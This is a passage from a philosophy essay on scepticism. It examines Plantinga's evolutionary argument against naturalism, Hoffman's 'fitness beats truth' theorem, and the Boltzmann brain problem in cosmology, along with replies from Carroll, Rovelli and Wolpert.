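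He supports step 2 with examples. An explorer lands on a distant planet and finds a device like a radio, which emits English sentences about the weather in Beijing and what Caesar ate for breakfast. She believes them at first, but once she realises that she has no idea what the device is for or who made it, she ought to stop believing them. Richard Taylor had used a similar example in 1963, in which a train passenger sees stones on a hillside that spell out a welcome to Wales. Taylor said it would be irrational for her to conclude from the stones that she is entering Wales if she also thought they had rolled into place by accident. He thought that people make the same mistake if they trust their senses while believing that those senses have a purposeless origin.

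Oppy replies to Taylor that stones arranged by accident would have no connection with the border, whereas biologists can explain how, without anyone intending it, eyes came to carry information about what is in front of them. The radio differs from our senses in the same way, because the explorer has no account of how it could have picked up facts about Beijing.

Plantinga's claim about inscrutable probabilities is harder to accept. He says that a person has a defeater for R if she has considered the possibility that a demon or alien scientists are deceiving her and can form no opinion about how likely it is. If that were right, the argument would not need evolution. Anyone who had read Descartes and could not judge how likely the demon was would already have a reason to doubt all her beliefs. This comes close to the premise that Pryor and the reliabilists reject, that we must rule out deception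 before we trust our senses.

Critics also reply that Plantinga is no better off, since he must use his own faculties to assess the argument and to believe in a God who made them reliable. He answers that only naturalists have acquired a reason to doubt their faculties. Traditional Christian belief holds that God made people capable of knowledge, so a Christian who thinks about her origins can conclude that her faculties are probably reliable. Bergmann's test gives the same result, because it prevents a person from relying on a source only if she already doubts it.

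But the comparison is not quite fair. The claim that someone created us does not by itself make reliable faculties likely either, since a creator might not have cared whether we know anything. Plantinga gets a high probability by adding that God wanted us to have knowledge. A naturalist can likewise add what biologists believe about how eyes and brains evolved, which makes it likely that her faculties are reliable too. If she cannot use that belief because her faculties produced it, then a theist cannot use his belief about what God wanted, for the same reason. So the circularity is no worse for the naturalist than for Plantinga, unless he has first shown that biology gives her a reason to doubt her faculties.

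Plantinga extends the argument to agnostics, including Hume. He agrees with Reid that Hume was arbitrary in trusting reason above perception, but he thinks Hume had a better ground for scepticism, because Hume had no idea where his faculties came from. However, an agnostic who accepted this argument would have a defeater for every premise of every argument for God's existence, so she could not reason her way to the belief in God that is supposed to free her from scepticism.

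### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Plantinga relied on invented examples to show that false beliefs can be useful. In a 2021 paper, Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues offered mathematical support for a related claim. They compared two strategies an animal could use to choose between resources on the basis of its sensations. An animal with the "truth" strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation, then picks the sensation whose most probable cause would benefit it most. An animal with the "fitness-only" strategy picks the sensation with the highest expected benefit.

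The two animals can make different choices. Suppose that a noise on the left comes from a tree worth 10 units of food with probability 0.4, and from each of two worthless trees with probability 0.3. A noise on the right comes from a bush worth 6 units with probability 0.4, and from each of two bushes worth 5 units with probability 0.3. The "truth" animal compares 10 with 6 and goes left, where it gets 4 units on average. The "fitness-only" animal goes right and gets 5.4 on average.

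The theorem concerns how often this sort of thing happens. The authors considered every possible assignment of benefits and prior probabilities to the states of the world, without assuming that any kind of assignment is more natural than another. If |X| is the number of different sensory states an animal can have, the probability that the "fitness-only" strategy does strictly better is at least:

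(|X| − 3) ÷ (|X| − 1)

That is about 0.78 for ten sensory states and 0.98 for a hundred. Hoffman concludes that natural selection would drive accurate perception to extinction. He compares the objects we see to the icons on a computer screen, which help us use the computer without resembling anything inside it.

The mathematics does not support so strong a conclusion. The "truth" animal does badly in the example because it considers only the most probable cause of each noise. An animal that kept track of all three probabilities on each side, and then worked out what each tree or bush was worth, would also go to the right, and it would know more of the truth than either of the others. So the theorem mainly shows that throwing away information about unlikely causes leads to worse choices.

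The assumption about benefits is doubtful too. Marlene Berke and colleagues objected in 2022 that earlier models had given animals a single purpose, whereas a person may want a stick as firewood on one occasion and as a weapon on another, and the stick looks the same either way. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent purposes increased.

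Like Plantinga's argument, Hoffman's casts doubt on the evidence it relies on. Biologists learned about natural selection by looking at finches and fossils, and on his view these are only icons. He has replied that the argument concerns perception, and that natural selection need not have distorted our logic and mathematics in the same way. That may protect the proof of his theorem, but to apply it to human beings he needs to know that we evolved by natural selection, which mathematics can't prove. Even if he is right, it does not follow that we know nothing about the world, because an icon that reliably shows where a file is gives its user some knowledge of the computer.

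### Brains that form by chance

Physicists have their own sceptical problem, which began with Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century work on heat. A system's entropy measures how many arrangements of its particles would look the same to us. Air spread evenly through a room has high entropy because vastly more arrangements look like that than have all the air in one corner. Random motion therefore almost always makes entropy rise until the system reaches equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy. But if a system lasts long enough, its entropy will sometimes fall by chance. The probability of a fall of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so large falls are far rarer than small ones.

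Boltzmann suggested in the 1890s that the whole universe might be in equilibrium, and that we live in a region where entropy once happened to fall. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* explains that, on this view, a fall just large enough to produce the world as it is now, with misleading fossils and history books, would be far more probable than the larger fall needed to produce a real past. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker saw that the past we infer from our documents would then almost certainly be an illusion. A fall that produced only a Boltzmann brain, a single brain with false memories of a whole life, would be more probable still.

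Boltzmann's suggestion is no longer popular, but Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, explains that present-day cosmology may have the same consequence. According to the standard model, the universe will go on expanding until it is almost empty, with a temperature slightly above absolute zero. If it stays like that for ever and undergoes random fluctuations, they will eventually produce brains. Carroll estimates that a brain would require a fall in entropy of about 10⁶⁶, and compares two imaginary universes of the same size:

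| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in seconds | about 10¹⁸ | about e^(10¹²²) |
| Ordinary observers | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ |
| Boltzmann brains | practically none | about e^(10¹²²) |

These estimates are very rough, but better ones would not change the comparison. In the long-lived universe, almost everyone who has experiences like ours is a random fluctuation, which would make the sceptical hypothesis a prediction of physics. But physicists may not be committed to that prediction. Carroll points out that empty space might decay into a different state before many brains could form, or settle into a quantum state in which no such fluctuations occur.

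### Theories that nobody could have reason to believe

Many physicists reject cosmologies of this kind by arguing that if one of them were true, we would probably be Boltzmann brains, and we are not. Carroll thinks this is a bad argument, because we cannot tell whether we are Boltzmann brains. Repeating an observation does not settle the question. Someone might point a radio telescope at the sky, detect the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and detect it again a second later, when a fluctuation would probably have gone. But in a universe that lasts long enough, most observers who remember looking twice are fluctuations too, and their memories are false.

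The argument also assumes that we should expect to be typical observers, which can lead to strange conclusions. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki imagined an even chance that Jupiter has a trillion intelligent inhabitants. If it does, nearly all the intelligent beings in the solar system live there. So if we expected to be typical, being human would be strong evidence that Jupiter is uninhabited, even if nobody had looked.

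Carroll himself objects that such cosmologies are "cognitively unstable". Suppose a physicist's data convince her that she lives in the long-lived universe. She then has to conclude that her data, memories and knowledge of physics are probably random too, so she no longer has any reason to believe in that universe. The theory may be true, but nobody could be justified in believing both that it is true and that she has good grounds for it. Carroll recommends giving such theories a prior probability of zero, or nearly zero.

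Carroll's diagnosis is right, but his remedy is questionable. He defends it partly on pragmatic grounds, and it may be sensible to ignore a theory that would make all inquiry pointless. But like other practical defences of belief, this does not make the theory less likely to be true. Carroll also considers keeping the cosmology and assuming that we are among its ordinary observers. He says this "seems like cheating", because we would be relying on a fact about ourselves that we cannot check. But we cannot check that the universe is short-lived either, if our only reason for thinking so is that we would like to trust our memories.

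Cosmologists still use the test. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) compares the numbers of ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains in a universe that repeats itself, and counts it in the model's favour that Boltzmann brains may not outnumber ordinary observers. *Realism about the external world* (2026) discusses a different solution, which assigns a very low probability to experience that continues without a pattern. A brain that formed by chance would have experience of this kind, because it would have almost no connection with its surroundings and whatever it saw next would be unrelated to its memories. On this proposal, we should expect our own experience to keep making sense. Like Schwarz's answer to the plum jam worlds, this depends on preferring orderly possibilities before we have any evidence for them.

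### Circular reasoning about records

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, challenge the argument at an earlier step by asking how physicists learned the laws it starts from. A law relates what happens at one time to what happens at another, so physicists cannot discover one from present observations alone and also need records of earlier experiments. If they trust those records, they have evidence for the laws but must deny that they are Boltzmann brains, whose records are accidental. If they don't, they have no reason to believe in the laws, and the argument cannot start. Rovelli and Wolpert compare its defenders to a prosecutor who shows the jury a video that incriminates a man and hides another that clears him.

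Rovelli and Wolpert admit that their own position is circular. We trust our records partly because entropy increases, which is why a footprint can be evidence of someone who walked along a beach earlier but not of someone who will walk there tomorrow. And we believe that entropy increases on the basis of our records. Rovelli and Wolpert see no harm in this as long as the whole picture is coherent and makes successful predictions. A sceptic will point out that we know about past successes only from records.

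Wolpert and Rovelli are less reassuring in a later paper with Jordan Scharnhorst, *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (2025). They argue that we can use Boltzmann's mathematics to work out how entropy is likely to change if we know its value at some time, but that the mathematics doesn't determine which time to start from. Imagine a ball in a bowl that someone keeps shaking, so that the ball is usually near the bottom. If you know only that it is high up the side now, it was probably lower a moment ago and will probably be lower a moment from now. If you know only that someone placed it at the rim a minute ago, you would expect it to have been coming down since.

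Low entropy is like a high position in the bowl. A physicist who starts only from the present value of entropy concludes that it was higher in the past and that her memories are therefore false. One who starts only from its value at the Big Bang concludes that entropy has been rising since then, which is the textbook view. The paper treats the two starting points as the same kind of assumption about different times. It recommends using everything we consider reliable, which means using both values. This rules out Boltzmann brains, but for some values it also implies that entropy was falling in the very recent past, contrary to the textbook view.

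Wolpert and colleagues also point out that the conclusion of a circular argument may still be true, even though its premises do not establish it. If an argument undermines its own premises, as in Carroll's case of cognitive instability, then its assumptions do not fit together and we need different ones. Neither flaw shows that we are not Boltzmann brains. They conclude that physics does not settle the matter, because every answer depends on what we consider probable before we look at the data.

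Their best example is a hypothesis on which entropy reached its minimum by chance in the year 1000. Everything that seems older, including Roman coins and dinosaur bones, would be a product of that fluctuation. But entropy would have risen normally since then, so the records of modern laboratories would be accurate, and physicists would have good evidence for the laws of mechanics from which the hypothesis starts. Instability is therefore no objection to the hypothesis. It may still be an objection for a cosmologist who believes in a long-lived universe because of light from distant supernovae, since that light would already have been travelling to us in the year 1000 and would also be a product of the fluctuation. In any case, someone who accepted the hypothesis would be a sceptic about ancient history but could still know that there is a table in front of her.

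*Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* leaves open how we know that our memories are a guide to the past, but suggests that natural selection probably built trust in memory into our brains. A naturalist may find this plausible, but she could not use it to answer someone who thinks we are Boltzmann brains, because the evidence for natural selection is itself a record of the past.

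### Whether such a reductio establishes scepticism

We can put the argument from Boltzmann brains in a general form. Let T be a scientific theory that we accept because of our observations.

1. Suppose that our observations give us knowledge of T.
2. Then T is true.
3. If T is true, our observations are not a guide to anything.
4. So our observations do not give us knowledge of T.

If step 3 is correct, this is a good argument, but it shows only that nobody knows T in this way. To show that our observations are worthless, the sceptic needs T to be true, and she has taken away our reason to believe it. Suppose a historian finds a letter in an archive saying that every document there is forged. If the letter is right, it is forged too, so she has no reason to trust it and has not learned that the other documents are forged. A chemist could give her a reason to think they are by dating their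 ink, because he does not rely on what the documents say. Scientists can likewise discover that one of our faculties is unreliable by using the others, but they cannot test all of them together, because they would have no faculty left to do it with.

The sceptic may answer that she never claimed to know T. She is showing naturalists that their own standards lead them to accept T and then to give up their reasons for it, so something in their position is wrong. Quine allowed the sceptic this kind of argument, and it is not circular, but it does not show *which* part of the position is wrong. Carroll would give up the cosmology, and Plantinga would give up naturalism. A naturalist who thinks accurate perception helps animals survive would reject Plantinga's estimate of P(R|N&E). Macarthur's argument leaves a similar choice, since a naturalist can avoid its conclusion by allowing that experiences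 are sometimes reasons.

To establish scepticism, the sceptic would have to show that every such revision still leaves us without knowledge, and none of these arguments shows this. If she says instead that T might be true for all we know, and that we must rule this out before we trust our observations, she is relying on the first premise of the standard argument and has taken only a new sceptical hypothesis from physics.
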